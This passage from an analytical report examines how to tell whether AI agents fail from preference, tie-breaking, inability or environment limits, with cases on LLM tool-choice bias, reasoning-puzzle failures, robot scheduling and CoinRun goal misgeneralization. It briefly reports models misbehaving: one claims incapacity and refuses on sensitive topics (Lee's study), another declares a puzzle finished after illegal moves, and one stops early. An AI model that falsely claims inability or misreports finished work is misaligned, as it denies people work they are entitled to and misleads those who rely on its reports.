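These figures depend on the runs being independent. If a deterministic arm starts from the same state each time, all 25 runs will have the same result. An average success rate of 10% could also come from an agent that always succeeds from a tenth of its starting positions and never from the rest. If she picked one position at random and ran the agent from there 25 times, she would have a 90% chance of seeing no successes, not 7.2%.

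Her vocabulary may lack a term for the feature that matters. If her notes record only whether C is clear, she will treat runs with and without a lid on B as repeats of the same test. She could ask the technician to toss a coin for each block and cover it if the coin lands heads. B and C would then sometimes be clear together, and the arm's behaviour in those runs would no longer depend on the technician's habit. She can also randomise other features she has not recorded, such as the lighting or the angle of the blocks, so that they don't always change with the feature she is testing, but this won't tell her which of them matters.

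### What a finite number of tests can prove

Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) prove in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* that the answer depends on whether the claim is about an average or about every case.

About 740 random tests are enough to estimate an agent's average success rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, however the agent works. An engineer who wants a separate average for each of many environments may need that many tests for each one, but if the environments overlap, the same tests can count towards several averages. Suppose 1,000 workshops each use a different set of 20 from the same 40 table layouts. She can test layouts drawn at random from all 40 and estimate each workshop's average from the results for its own layouts. Wu and colleagues show that the number of tests then needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of workshops.

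Claims about every case are much harder to establish. In their main negative result, *n* yes-or-no facts describe each case, so there are 2ⁿ cases, and the engineer wants to estimate how many of them the agent fails, to within M. For large enough *n*, if the number of tests multiplied by 2M + 1 is no more than a quarter of the number of cases, no method can do this with a success rate of two thirds for every agent. With 30 facts, there are about 1.07 billion cases. If 30 is large enough for the theorem to hold, even 1.3 million tests cannot guarantee that success rate for an estimate within 100 of the true number.

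The proof compares an agent that never fails with one that fails in 201 consecutive cases, starting at a random point. With 1.3 million tests, the chance of hitting any of those cases is at most 25%. If the tests miss them all, the engineer sees a perfect record from both agents. An estimate of 100 failures or fewer is then too far off for the agent with 201, and any higher estimate is too far off for the agent with none. Limiting the agents to simple programs does not help, because a very short program can fail on one range of cases.

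The same calculation applies if we count successes instead of failures. An agent that can put A on B in 201 cases out of a billion will probably look just like one that never can. This supports the view that no number of failed attempts can by itself show that an agent is unable to do something in every state or for every prompt.

Wu and colleagues also describe an exception. A *parity function* checks whether the number of "yes" answers among certain facts is odd or even, and any two different parity functions disagree in exactly half of all cases. If an engineer knows that an agent computes some parity function, any given wrong guess about which one has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten random tests. A finite number of tests can therefore support a claim about every case if the engineer knows something about how the tested cases relate to the others. Physics provides some of this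 knowledge for the arm, since a movement that works with a lid on C will still clear the table when someone takes the lid away.

### Which tests settle a case

An engineer can make the most progress by resetting the table to the same physical state and asking for B first. If the arm puts A on B ten times in a row, no hard limit prevents it from doing so in that state. She then returns to the original goal and combines the small penalty with a change of order.

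- If the choice follows the order when there is no charge, and any charge on the chosen block reverses it, the cause is a tie-breaking rule.
- If the choice ignores the order and changes only when the charge exceeds 0.4, the cause is a preference worth 0.4.
- If the choice follows the order but survives small charges, the arm probably has incomplete preferences or gives a bonus to the first option.

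If the request for B fails repeatedly, she should try other wordings and more planning time, and then steer the arm to B herself. If any attempt succeeds from the same state, a valid plan exists, so the failure came from the agent. If they all fail, she still needs a proof that no plan exists before she can attribute the failure to the environment.

Some cases remain unresolved after all five tests. Adding a charge cannot distinguish a tie from a ranking that puts cost first and C second, and changing the order does not help if the tie-breaking rule does not depend on the order. When nobody can find a plan onto B or prove that there is none, the failure may be due to the environment or the agent. If the agent has a fixed policy that cannot be given new goals and is unaffected by charges, the engineer can only make physical changes to the table, and each may alter more than she intended.

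## What the repeated choices of language-model agents show

Anyone can ask a language model for B, but the wording of the request can change the choice. An agent that keeps calling the same weather service may rate it higher, may be responding to its place in a list or the wording of its description, or may be unable to use the others. Effects of order or wording are a language model's closest equivalent to the arm's tie-breaking rule.

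### Choosing among tools that do the same job

Many language-model agents act by calling *tools*, outside services such as a weather forecast or a translator. The prompt gives each available tool's name, description and required inputs, and the model picks a tool. *BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested how models choose when every listed tool could do the job.

The researchers took tools from the online marketplace RapidAPI and sorted them into ten groups of five, with all the tools in a group doing the same job. For each group, they generated 100 requests that any of the five could answer and that favoured no provider. The tools were therefore interchangeable for those requests, although real services can still differ in speed or in how awkward their inputs are. The researchers ran each request five times, rotating the list so that every tool came first once.

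A model with no bias would call each tool 20% of the time. To measure the departure from this, the researchers used total variation distance, which PCML also uses to compare predictions:

δ = ½ Σ |Pᵢ − 1/5|, summing over the five tools.

Here Pᵢ is the share of calls that went to tool *i*. They then did the same calculation for the five list positions. An agent that always called the same tool would score 0.8 for tools and 0 for positions, because the rotation puts that tool in each position equally often. An agent that always called the first tool on the list would score 0 for tools and 0.8 for positions.

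| Model | Departure from an even choice of tools | Departure from an even choice of positions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.277 | 0.391 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 |

These are large departures. For example, the tool score would be 0.33 if one tool got 53% of the calls and the other four got about 12% each.

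Order mattered most in the groups where no tool was a clear favourite. A tie-breaking rule would produce this pattern. Blankenstein and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models favoured the first of several identical tools. Shuffling the list for every request can cancel this effect, but it does not stop a model from favouring a particular tool wherever it appears.

### What the favourite has going for it

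To find out what the models were responding to, Blankenstein and colleagues changed the tools' names and descriptions without changing the tools themselves. They calculated the proportion of calls that moved from the distance between the tools' old and new shares of calls. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, replacing all the descriptions and input descriptions with random text moved 45% of calls. Randomizing only the most popular tool's description moved 42%, and swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular tools moved 34%. Scrambling the names had a smaller and less consistent effect. GPT-3.5-turbo was less sensitive overall but also responded more to descriptions than to names. The results varied a lot between groups, and the same change could reverse the model's choices in one group and barely affect them in another.

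A model choosing from a list knows a tool mainly through its description, so it is sensible to prefer the tool whose description best fits the request. Sensitivity to wording therefore doesn't show that the models had no real preference. The similarity between request and description was the best single predictor of a tool's share, although a linear model using seven such features explained less than 40% of the variation. Random text removes the facts in a description along with its style, so the experiment can't separate a model that prefers what a tool offers from one that responds to the wording. Separating the two would take several descriptions that state the same facts in different words.

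Some of the bias had no obvious source in the text, since choices stayed uneven even when the researchers scrambled names, descriptions and inputs together. Training may explain part of it. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B further on about 3.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) full of material about one language-identification tool. The tool's share of choices rose from 0.6% to 12.2% after a third of the training, then barely changed, ending at 12.8%. Repeated exposure can evidently make a model more likely to choose a tool, but this tool's share was still below the 20% that an even split would have given it.

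One result looks more like a limit than a preference. To remove the bias, Blankenstein and colleagues had a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, list the tools that could handle each request, and a program then picked one of these at random. This evened out GPT-4.1 mini's calls in the groups of tools they illustrate, except that one weather tool remained underused. They suggest that GPT-4.1 mini may have had difficulty using this tool even when it had no alternative. If so, part of what looked like a preference among weather tools was an inability to use one of them. Qwen3-14B could also be responsible, because in tests with five suitable tools it missed about 14% of them. Giving GPT-4.1 mini only the underused tool, without Qwen3-14B's filtering, would show which explanation is right.

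### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

With the tools, the models completed most of their tasks. A dispute that began in June 2025 shows how hard it is to establish that a model can't do a task, even when it fails repeatedly.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, on four puzzles. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. The researchers analysed 25 attempts at each size of each puzzle, and a simulator checked every move.

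In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must rebuild the stack on another peg by moving one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks this takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023.

In the river-crossing puzzle, N actors and their N managers have to cross in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's manager unless his own manager is there too.

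The models did well on small puzzles, got worse as the puzzles grew, and then failed completely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi almost perfectly with five disks but began to fail at around eight. It also failed a river-crossing puzzle with three pairs, which needs only 11 crossings. As the puzzles neared the size at which the models failed, the models wrote out less reasoning, although most were far below their length limits. Giving them the method for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that carry over to harder cases.

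Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. He credits the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing. His clearest point was that some of the river crossings had no solution. The researchers had used a three-person boat with six or more pairs, but no more than five pairs can cross in a boat that size. In this report's terms, they had counted an environment limit as a failure of the agent.

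He also argued that long answers run into length limits. At about 10 tokens per move, a 64,000-token answer can fit the solution for 12 disks but not 13. He suggested that models sometimes stop by choice, too. When someone else repeated the test, the model wrote in one output that the pattern continued and that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". A program that checks only the final list of moves would mark this as a failure, even though the model may have been able to continue.

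Finally, Lawsen asked models for a short computer program that would print the solution for 15 disks. He reports very high accuracy from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5, but admits that he ran too few trials for a reliable estimate. An earlier version wrongly assumed that models had to write out the whole list of moves again at every step, which made the length limit seem to explain failures at seven or eight disks. After correcting this, he acknowledged that most models failed well before they ran out of room, and relied instead on the idea that they chose to stop.

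### What was left after the replies

Shojaee and colleagues accepted that the river crossings with six or more pairs have no solution, and dropped them. They noted that the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, including on crossings that can be solved.

The length limit cannot explain the failures with eight disks, since 255 moves take only about 2,550 tokens. Stopping early cannot explain an illegal move either, because a model that stops early leaves an unfinished list whose moves may all be correct. Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move typically came around move 40 with eight disks, and within the first 100 or so with ten. *BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example from a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, working without a separate thinking stage. It made an illegal move at step 23 of a seven-disk puzzle that needs 127 moves, wrote about 40 more lines of invalid moves, and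 then wrote that it had finished.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the length explanation directly by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time. Each request started from the position that the last one had reached. They ran ten trials for each number of disks from three to ten. The model still failed once there were about eight disks, so long answers were not the whole problem.

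Small slips could explain why models fail at long Tower of Hanoi puzzles. The eight-disk puzzle takes at least 255 moves, and a model that gets 99% of its moves right would make that many correct moves in a row only about 8% of the time. To rule out slips caused by random sampling, Shojaee and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 always take its most probable next token. It then failed every eight-disk attempt, whereas with sampling it had solved 18.2% of them. This is only weak evidence against sampling as the cause, because 25 attempts without sampling are nearly identical and tell us little more than one would. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results are better evidence against a steady rate of slips, because it got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve.

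Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also repeated the river crossings, using only puzzles that have solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro could handle 100 pairs with a boat for four. This puzzle can be solved in 197 crossings by repeating one routine, in which the same pair rows another pair across and comes back for the next. The model had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where far fewer sequences of crossings work. It easily handled the boat for two. The models that Shojaee and colleagues tested had mostly failed with that boat and three pairs, so whatever stopped them was not a limit on language models in general.

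Two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro taking turns at the Tower of Hanoi began to struggle with only four disks. In most trials they made legal moves but went back and forth without finishing. They also kept writing at length, so low effort does not explain their failure. A single copy did better, so the way models are connected can create a limit that neither copy has alone.

Models also write less reasoning as they near the point of failure, which is harder to interpret. A model may write less because it can't make progress, or it may fail because it stops reasoning too early. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 still failed the hardest puzzles when given extra attempts, which suggests they lacked the ability, but many short attempts are not equivalent to one long one.

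The evidence supports a fairly narrow agent limit. Valid plans existed, but these models could not reliably write them out move by move, even when given the method. Lawsen's small test suggests that some of them could produce a program that generates a valid plan. Shojaee and colleagues object that such programs are probably in the training data and that relying on one shows little about reasoning. They may be right about reasoning, but on the conditional account of ability, whether a model can solve a puzzle depends on what it is permitted to do. A model allowed to write and run code can solve a 15-disk puzzle that it may be unable to solve by listing moves. All these results come from 2025 models, so they do not establish a limit for later ones.

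### Changing the names and keeping the problem

Renaming the blocks, as the previous section described, shows whether a label affects a choice. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) use renaming to find out whether a large language model (LLM) fails because the problem is hard or because it can't interpret the words.

In one experiment, researchers took 40 blocks-world problems for which a simple search had found the shortest plan, and replaced some of the names of facts and actions, such as "clear" or "stack", with meaningless tokens. They did this consistently within each problem and left the preconditions, effects and goals the same, so every plan that had worked still worked once translated. Most search planners would return the same plan under the new names. Qwen 2.5-72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters, handled the renaming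 less well than those planners would.

| Names replaced | Problems solved, out of 40 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27 | 67.5% |
| 25% | 25 | 62.5% |
| 50% | 19 | 47.5% |
| 75% | 15 | 37.5% |
| 100% | 16 | 40.0% |

The model attempted a plan every time, so refusals cannot explain the drop in problems solved. Its extra failures came from actions that were badly written or impossible in the current state. When all the names were scrambled, it failed at least 11 problems that it had solved with ordinary names. On those problems, the limit was in the model itself and appeared only with the scrambled wording.

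Forty problems is a small sample, and another comparison by Debnath and colleagues makes the results harder to interpret. They gave each of four models 40 problems from the ordinary blocks world and 40 different problems, not renamed copies, from a version with meaningless names.

| Model | Ordinary names | Meaningless names |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 30.0% | 35.0% |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 40.0% | 0.0% |
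| Gemma2-9B | 40.0% | 27.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Here Qwen 2.5-72B did slightly better with the meaningless names. The two sets may differ in difficulty, so this does not overturn the first result, where each problem served as its own control. But the model's score with ordinary names was less than half its score in the renaming test, and Debnath and colleagues say they cannot explain its pattern across the two sets. The renaming test needs repeating on more problems before anyone relies on the size of the drop.

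None of the four models solved any of 40 package-delivery problems. By the calculation in the previous section, the 95% upper bound on each model's success rate on such problems is about 7%. The researchers did not test the leading commercial models and make no claim about them.

They also looked for a measure of difficulty that ignores what the names mean. The best one adds up estimates of how far away each unmet goal would be if no action ever undid anything. Averaged over three kinds of problem, its rank correlation with the length of the shortest plan was 0.931, where 1 would be a perfect match. An engineer could use it to pick problems of similar difficulty and check whether a model's failures vary with the vocabulary.

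### When a model claims that it cannot do something

Qwen 2.5-72B never refused, but chatbots often do, and they sometimes describe a refusal as an inability. Lee (2025), in *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models*, calls this "learned incapacity". (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.) The name comes from learned helplessness, in which animals or people stop trying to escape something unpleasant after finding that nothing they do helps. According to Lee, training can similarly teach a model to withhold the kind of analysis on sensitive subjects that it gives freely on others.

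The idea is plausible, but the evidence is a single 86-turn conversation in Korean between Lee and an unnamed commercial model. Lee sorted the replies by hand into refusals, normal answers and remarks about the model's own role. The model analysed the Korean market for recruitment start-ups in detail, but when Lee asked about its own provider, it said it had no access to internal documents and could not judge whether the company was acting legally.

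This comparison doesn't hold the task constant. Anyone can discuss a market using public information, but a judgement about a company's hidden motives may need facts that the model doesn't have. Asking for the same judgement about a rival company, with only the name changed, would have been a better test.

A more serious problem is that Lee chose the material partly because the model had refused on sensitive subjects and answered on others, which is also the paper's main finding. Lee also deliberately pressed the model by pointing out contradictions and asking it to explain them, and it eventually agreed that its behaviour was an "obvious inconsistency" from the outside. Chatbots often agree with a persistent user, so this admission is poor evidence about what caused the earlier replies.

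Some of the replies that Lee counts as refusals look more like answers. Two are concessions that the model's advice could come across as a sales pitch, and another is an objection to Lee's claim to have worked out how to manipulate the model's internals. The 86 turns are also not independent observations, because a chatbot's earlier replies are part of its input, so an early refusal can make later ones more likely.

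Lee also offers a formula in which the tendency to refuse depends on A − C, where A is the pressure from training and C is the model's competence at the task. Nobody measured either quantity. Even perfect measurements of the tendency would not distinguish a model under strong pressure from one with little competence, because the formula uses only the difference between A and C. The idea of learned incapacity is supposed to capture this distinction.

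Lee does not claim that the pattern is common or that it reveals how the model works inside. The conversation can support the modest point that a model may say it cannot do something when a reader has good reason to doubt it, but it cannot show that the model had the ability or that training took it away.

### An experiment that would separate the three readings

Suppose an agent nearly always calls weather service C and rarely calls B. An engineer can first call B herself with correct inputs to check that the service works. She then gives the agent only B for 25 requests and checks the forecasts, since a model may call a tool with the wrong inputs. If the agent fails, she rewords B's description without changing the facts and tries again, because the renaming results suggest that unfamiliar words alone can cause a failure.

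If the agent can use B, she offers both services and varies which comes first, which of two neutral names each one has, and which of four pairs of descriptions she uses. All four pairs give the same facts in different words. She sends each of the 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 versions of the prompt 25 times, always in a new conversation, and gets 400 choices. C comes first in 200 of them, so she can measure the effect of order to within about 10 percentage points.

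| Reading | B alone | C moved to second place | Same facts in other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable preference for something C offers | Works | Still C | Still C |
| Effect of order | Works | Changes to B | Whichever comes first |
| Effect of wording | Works | Still C | May change to B |
| Limit on using B | Fails | Still C | Still C, unless the new words make B usable |

Order will probably explain only part of the agent's choices. If the agent calls C 90% of the time when it comes first and 60% when it comes second, order accounts for a difference of 30 points, but C still gets 75% of the calls on average. The engineer can check whether the remaining preference depends on a name or particular wording. If it depends on neither, she can tell the agent to keep costs down, then raise the stated price of C until the agent switches, much as the colour questions described earlier measured a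 liking for red. She should also use a fixed version of the model throughout. Blankenstein and colleagues had to repeat all their DeepSeek runs after the company updated the model without notice mid-experiment.

The same approach works for a puzzle. The engineer uses a solver to confirm that a solution exists, then asks the model for ten moves at a time, with ordinary names in half the trials and scrambled names in the other half. She counts illegal moves, unfinished lists and refusals separately. If the model used to leave its lists unfinished but completes the puzzle ten moves at a time, the length of the answer was the obstacle. If illegal moves appear only with scrambled names, the wording causes the failure. If they appear just as often with both sets of names, and better prompts and more time to think make no difference, the most likely explanation is a limit on that model's planning.

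## When the distinction matters for operations and for generalisation

Finding out why an agent always makes the same choice takes time and can disrupt its work. Users of a capability model often need only an accurate prediction, so whether the cause is worth finding depends on what they could do differently if they knew it.

### What a test is worth

Suppose a robot delivers one parcel a day and has always taken the same one of two routes. That route closes on 5% of days. Until the first closure, a robot that can use the other route behaves exactly like one that can't. When the route closes, the first robot takes a detour, which costs 2, and the second fails to deliver, which costs 100. The expected cost is therefore 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 a day for the first robot and 0.05 × 100 = 5 a day for the second.

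The gap of 4.9 a day is not the value of a test, because learning that the robot is stuck does not deliver any parcels. The operator needs something to do with the result. Say she can pay a courier 1 a day to stand by and make the delivery whenever the usual route is closed. If *p* is the probability that the robot cannot use the other route, going without the courier costs an average of

0.1(1 − *p*) + 5*p* = 0.1 + 4.9*p*

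a day. She should hire the courier if this comes to more than 1, which happens when *p* is above 0.9/4.9, or about 18%. With a perfect test, she would pay the courier only if the robot needed one, and her average cost would be 0.1(1 − *p*) + *p* = 0.1 + 0.9*p*. The value of the test is the difference between that and the cost of her best choice without it.

| Chance that the robot cannot use the other route | Best choice without a test | Daily cost without a test | Daily cost with a perfect test | Value of the test per day |
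|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No courier | 0.149 | 0.109 | 0.04 |
| 10% | No courier | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| 20% | Courier | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| 50% | Courier | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 90% | Courier | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

A test is useful only if some result would change her decision. No test helps if the courier charges more than 5 a day, because she should never hire him, or less than 0.1, because she should always hire him. Testing whether the robot prefers the usual route or picks it by a tie-breaking rule doesn't help here either, because the robot would take the detour in both cases. That test would be useful if she wanted the robot to use the other route on ordinary days, because she could reorder the input file if there was a tie but would have to outweigh a preference. Separating an environment limit from an agent limit is useful only if she can fix one of them, for example by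 unlocking a gate or by giving the robot longer to plan.

An informative test is worthless if none of its possible results would change the decision. Suppose robots that can use the other route pass a trial 90% of the time, and the rest never pass. If *p* starts at 1%, a failed trial raises it to about 9%. That is still below 18%, so she would go without the courier whatever the result.

She may also get the information for free by waiting. At 10% she does without the courier, and the first closure will show her what the robot can do. That closure comes after 20 days on average, so testing today saves 0.4 a day, or about 8 in total. If the trial costs more than 8, she should wait.

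### Explaining gaps in a rover's schedule

The people who plan the days of NASA's Perseverance rover can change almost everything about a plan, so they have good reason to want to know what caused it to turn out as it did. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020), written before the rover landed, describes two programs for these planners. Copilot makes the schedule, and Crosscheck explains why an activity is missing from it.

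Copilot takes a list of activities, each with requirements such as permitted start times or the use of the rover's arm. It schedules the activities in order of priority, giving each one a time that meets its requirements and never moving it afterwards. Copilot could easily have searched more thoroughly on Earth, but it had to match the scheduler planned for the rover, whose share of the onboard processor is several thousand times slower than a typical laptop.

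This shortcut can create an agent limit. Suppose activity X can use the arm at 10:00 or 11:00, while lower-priority activity Y can use it only at 10:00. If Copilot puts X at 10:00, it cannot place Y, even though both would fit with X at 11:00. Preferences are easier to rule out, because the scheduler treats every activity from the planning staff as mandatory, so if an activity is missing, the scheduler failed to place it.

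Crosscheck first finds the earliest point at which the activity fails. It reruns the scheduler with the missing activity and only some of the higher-priority ones, halving the range each time, so 16 activities need about four runs. Changing anything later in the order would not help. Crosscheck then works out when each requirement could be met and looks for the smallest set of requirements that have no time in common. It checks single requirements first, then pairs, then threes, and never had to go beyond three with realistic plans. If the requirements do share some time, the obstacle must be the battery charge, the limit on how much power the rover can draw at once, the heating, or the rules on how long the rover sleeps and stays awake, and the scheduler reports which of these it is.

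| Why the activity did not fit | What the planning staff could change |
|---|---|
| Its permitted start times clash with a radio session | Widen the start times |
| It must follow another activity, which does not leave it a suitable time | Move the earlier activity, or widen the start times |
| The drill must be stowed, and nothing earlier in the plan stows it | Add an activity that stows the drill, or begin the plan with it stowed |
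| The battery would fall below its minimum | Move an activity that uses a lot of energy to later in the plan |
| Too many devices would draw power at once | Move one of the activities that draw the most power |
| The heater would have to run outside its permitted hours | Change the start times |

For the battery, Crosscheck also lists what used the energy. In one example, the three largest energy uses were all heaters warming up equipment, which few people would guess from the name of the missing activity.

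Agrawal and colleagues report that in weekly trials the staff could usually tell from these notes what to change, though this is the developers' own account, with no comparison group. They add that users needed to know that the scheduler works in priority order, and the example of X and Y shows why. With X at 10:00, Crosscheck would correctly report that Y's permitted time and the arm's free time do not overlap, but this doesn't prove that no schedule could hold both. Moving X might help if Y first fails after the scheduler places X, but not if Y fails even with nothing else in the plan.

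Both programs were in daily use by March 2021 (Yelamanchili, Rabideau and colleagues, 2021, *Ground and Onboard Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission*). The rover's own planner took over on 5 October 2023. Parjan and Gaines (2024, *In OBP We Trust*) confirm that it neither looks ahead nor reconsiders a placement, which saves a lot of computation but makes it less able to find the best schedule. On some Martian days, staff on Earth take the search order into account (slides from JPL, the NASA laboratory that runs the rover, 2025). The mission uses a tool called Crosscheck to try to catch activities that will not fit before it sends the plan (Connell, Reich and colleagues, 2025, *Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software*). Connell, Reich and colleagues also found that earning people's trust in the system was often harder than writing the software.

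*Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) reports that the planner had carried out 257 plans over 429 Martian days by January 2025. Of the 159 anomaly reports the mission had filed since October 2023, 25 concerned the new system, and six of those concerned activities that failed. In one case, an activity did not get into the schedule, partly because of the rover's software and partly because of inconsistent models of the rover's power and mistakes in the ground model about which activities could run at the same time.

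The ground model also tends to predict a lower battery charge than the rover has, so it can rule out activities for which there is enough energy. The mission responded by marking some activities as optional and letting the rover add them if time and power allowed, so nobody had to determine in advance whether it could do them. Waldram reports that atmospheric observations overwhelmingly did fit.

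### Assigning work to other agents

A manager who hands out jobs may never learn how anyone does them. *Capability Models and Their Applications in Planning* (Zhang, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2015) presents a capability model designed for this situation. The model gives the probability that an agent has some way of getting from one partly described state to another. A program can learn it from records that show only parts of the start and end states of each job.

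In one example, people deliver packages and sometimes forget to bring a trolley. The manager sees only how many packages arrive. She also has robots that can fetch things and whose actions are fully known. If she learns from the model that a trolley makes delivery more likely, she can send a robot with one.

For each combination of circumstances, the model counts successes (*a*) and failures (*b*) and estimates the probability of success as *a*/(*a* + *b*). Suppose both counts start at 1, and one worker delivers 2 of 10 packages without a trolley and 8 of 10 with one. The estimates are 3/12 = 0.25 and 9/12 = 0.75. If a failed delivery carries a penalty of 100, sending a robot with a trolley reduces the expected penalty by 50, so it is worth doing if the errand itself adds a penalty of less than 50.

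The calculation assumes that the trolley causes the difference. If the worker brings one only when she is well rested, giving her one when she is tired may not help much. A trolley helps if she fails because she cannot carry heavy packages, but it does little if she can carry them and prefers to leave them until last.

Zhang and colleagues define the probability as the chance that a plan exists, but the counts measure what the agent did. If the robot arm from the earlier sections puts A on C in 98 runs with C clear, the estimated probability of getting A onto B in that state falls to 1/100. A manager who relies on this estimate will give every job involving B to another arm. She loses little if the other arm is available, but the first arm gets no more chances to put A on B, so its habit continues to look like an inability.

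Old counts also make the estimate slow to change. If an engineer reprogrammed the arm so that it always put A on B when asked, the estimate would reach one half only after 98 successes in a row. Zhang and colleagues suggest occasionally dividing all the counts by a constant. Dividing by 10 would reduce the number of successes needed from 98 to 10.

They tested the idea only on a small scale. They trained a model on 20 problems with three blocks, after removing one to five actions from each recorded plan, and used it to produce one joint plan with two robot actions and one step for a person. The plan left open how the person would do that step and whether she could. They defend such plans by arguing that a manager with incomplete knowledge can't do better, which is fair, but a manager who can run a test can improve her knowledge first.

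### When a habit becomes a precondition

During the first phase of the rover's new system, the mission added automatic constraints to every plan to keep the activities in a fixed order. It did this to build trust, and later lifted the restriction. Someone who learned a model of the rover from first-phase records could easily have concluded, wrongly, that a certain photograph, for example, was possible only after a drive.

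A learning method can make this mistake because it is cautious. *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (2021) presents an algorithm that learns the preconditions and effects of actions from recorded runs and guarantees that any plan built from them will work. To keep that guarantee, the algorithm has to treat a fact as a precondition until a recorded run includes the action succeeding without that fact.

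Suppose the arm put A on B in many recorded runs, always with the lid on C, and the lamp in the room was on in about half of them. The algorithm soon drops the lamp, since the chance that it was on in all of the first ten runs is only 1 in 1,024. It never drops the lid, so "the lid is on C" becomes a precondition of putting A on B, much like the one iCaML can learn from a policy-following arm.

An engineer then removes the lid and asks a planner that uses this model to put A on B. The arm has no action that puts a lid on C, so the planner finds no plan. It could even use the method described earlier to prove that none exists. The proof would be sound for the model, but the real arm could still put A on B.

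More data of the same kind would not correct the error, because the arm's policy never picks B while C is clear. A single success at this, after someone asks for B by name or steers the arm to it, would remove the false precondition. The number of recorded runs the algorithm needs grows only in proportion to the size of the model, but that number is enough only for problems like those in the records.

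A more permissive learner might keep a precondition only after seeing the action fail without it. If the arm has never tried to put A on a covered block, this learner leaves out "B is clear". A planner using the learned model will then plan to put A on B even when B has a lid on it, and the arm will fail.

If the operator's model of the delivery robot wrongly rules out the other route, she pays 1 a day for a courier when the detours would have cost 0.1, which wastes 0.9. If the model wrongly includes the route, she loses 5 a day when the courier would have cost 1, which wastes 4. With these costs, she should rely on the cautious model, which rules out the route, until she is at least 82% sure that the robot can take the detour. If a courier cost 4 a day, wrongly ruling out the route would waste 3.9 and wrongly including it would waste 1, so she would need to be only about 20% sure.

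### An agent that learned to reach the wrong target

A model can also be right about every outcome so far and still fail on new tasks because it misidentifies the agent's aim. A well-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When researchers moved the coin, the agent still made its way to the end of the level but generally ignored the coin.

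In training, going to the end of the level and going for the coin always earned the same reward, so nothing pushed the agent towards either one. A capability model built from the training levels would have rated it excellent at collecting coins. Someone who knew the agent was heading for the end of the level would have predicted the failure.

Success rates can hide this kind of error. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) found that a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right still got the coin in 59.13% of levels after it was moved. A program that cycled at random between three ways of moving right got the coin in 55.50%, because the coin was often in its path. The agent's small advantage may come only from being better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. The paper also describes a situation in which the standard agent got stuck while another agent, trained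 with a different algorithm, went back for the coin. The coin was therefore within reach, so an environment limit cannot explain why the standard agent missed it.

The agent was not completely indifferent to the coin, though. The 2021 researchers worked out how often an agent would pick up an invisible coin by accident, and their agent picked up the coin more often than that, even when it had trained only with the coin at the end. It is hard to say whether the agent was able to pursue the coin because, like the policy-following arm, it took no goal as input, so nobody could ask it to.

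Knowing what had gone wrong pointed to an easy remedy, which was to vary the coin's position during training. More levels with the coin at the end would have taught the agent nothing new about the coin. When the 2021 researchers put the coin in random places in some of the training levels, the agents went wrong less often as the share of those levels rose. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original failure and then spread the training coins over the last 20% of each level. The resulting agent coped with coins anywhere in the level.

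### Game programs that seemed to play badly when winning

Strong Go programs used to puzzle human players by giving away points late in games they were winning. A tie between moves explains this better than the weakness at endgames that a spectator might have inferred. In Go the player with more points wins, and DeepMind's AlphaZero and similar programs learned only from whether they won. *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (Pasqualini, Amato et al., 2022) explains that such a program may play moves that lose points because it counts all winning final positions as equal.

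A program that is weak at endgames should lose points even when the game is close, and so lose some games it could have won, whereas a program that is indifferent to the margin should stop giving points away once they affect the result. The indifference does no harm to someone who only wants to beat an opponent, but it matters to a student who copies the program's moves. Pasqualini and colleagues mention teaching as a case where it causes trouble.

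KataGo, an open-source Go program, has a preference where AlphaZero had a tie. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes how he added a reward for the score to the usual reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss:

*u*(*x*) = *c* · (2/π) · arctan((*x* − *x*₀)/*b*).

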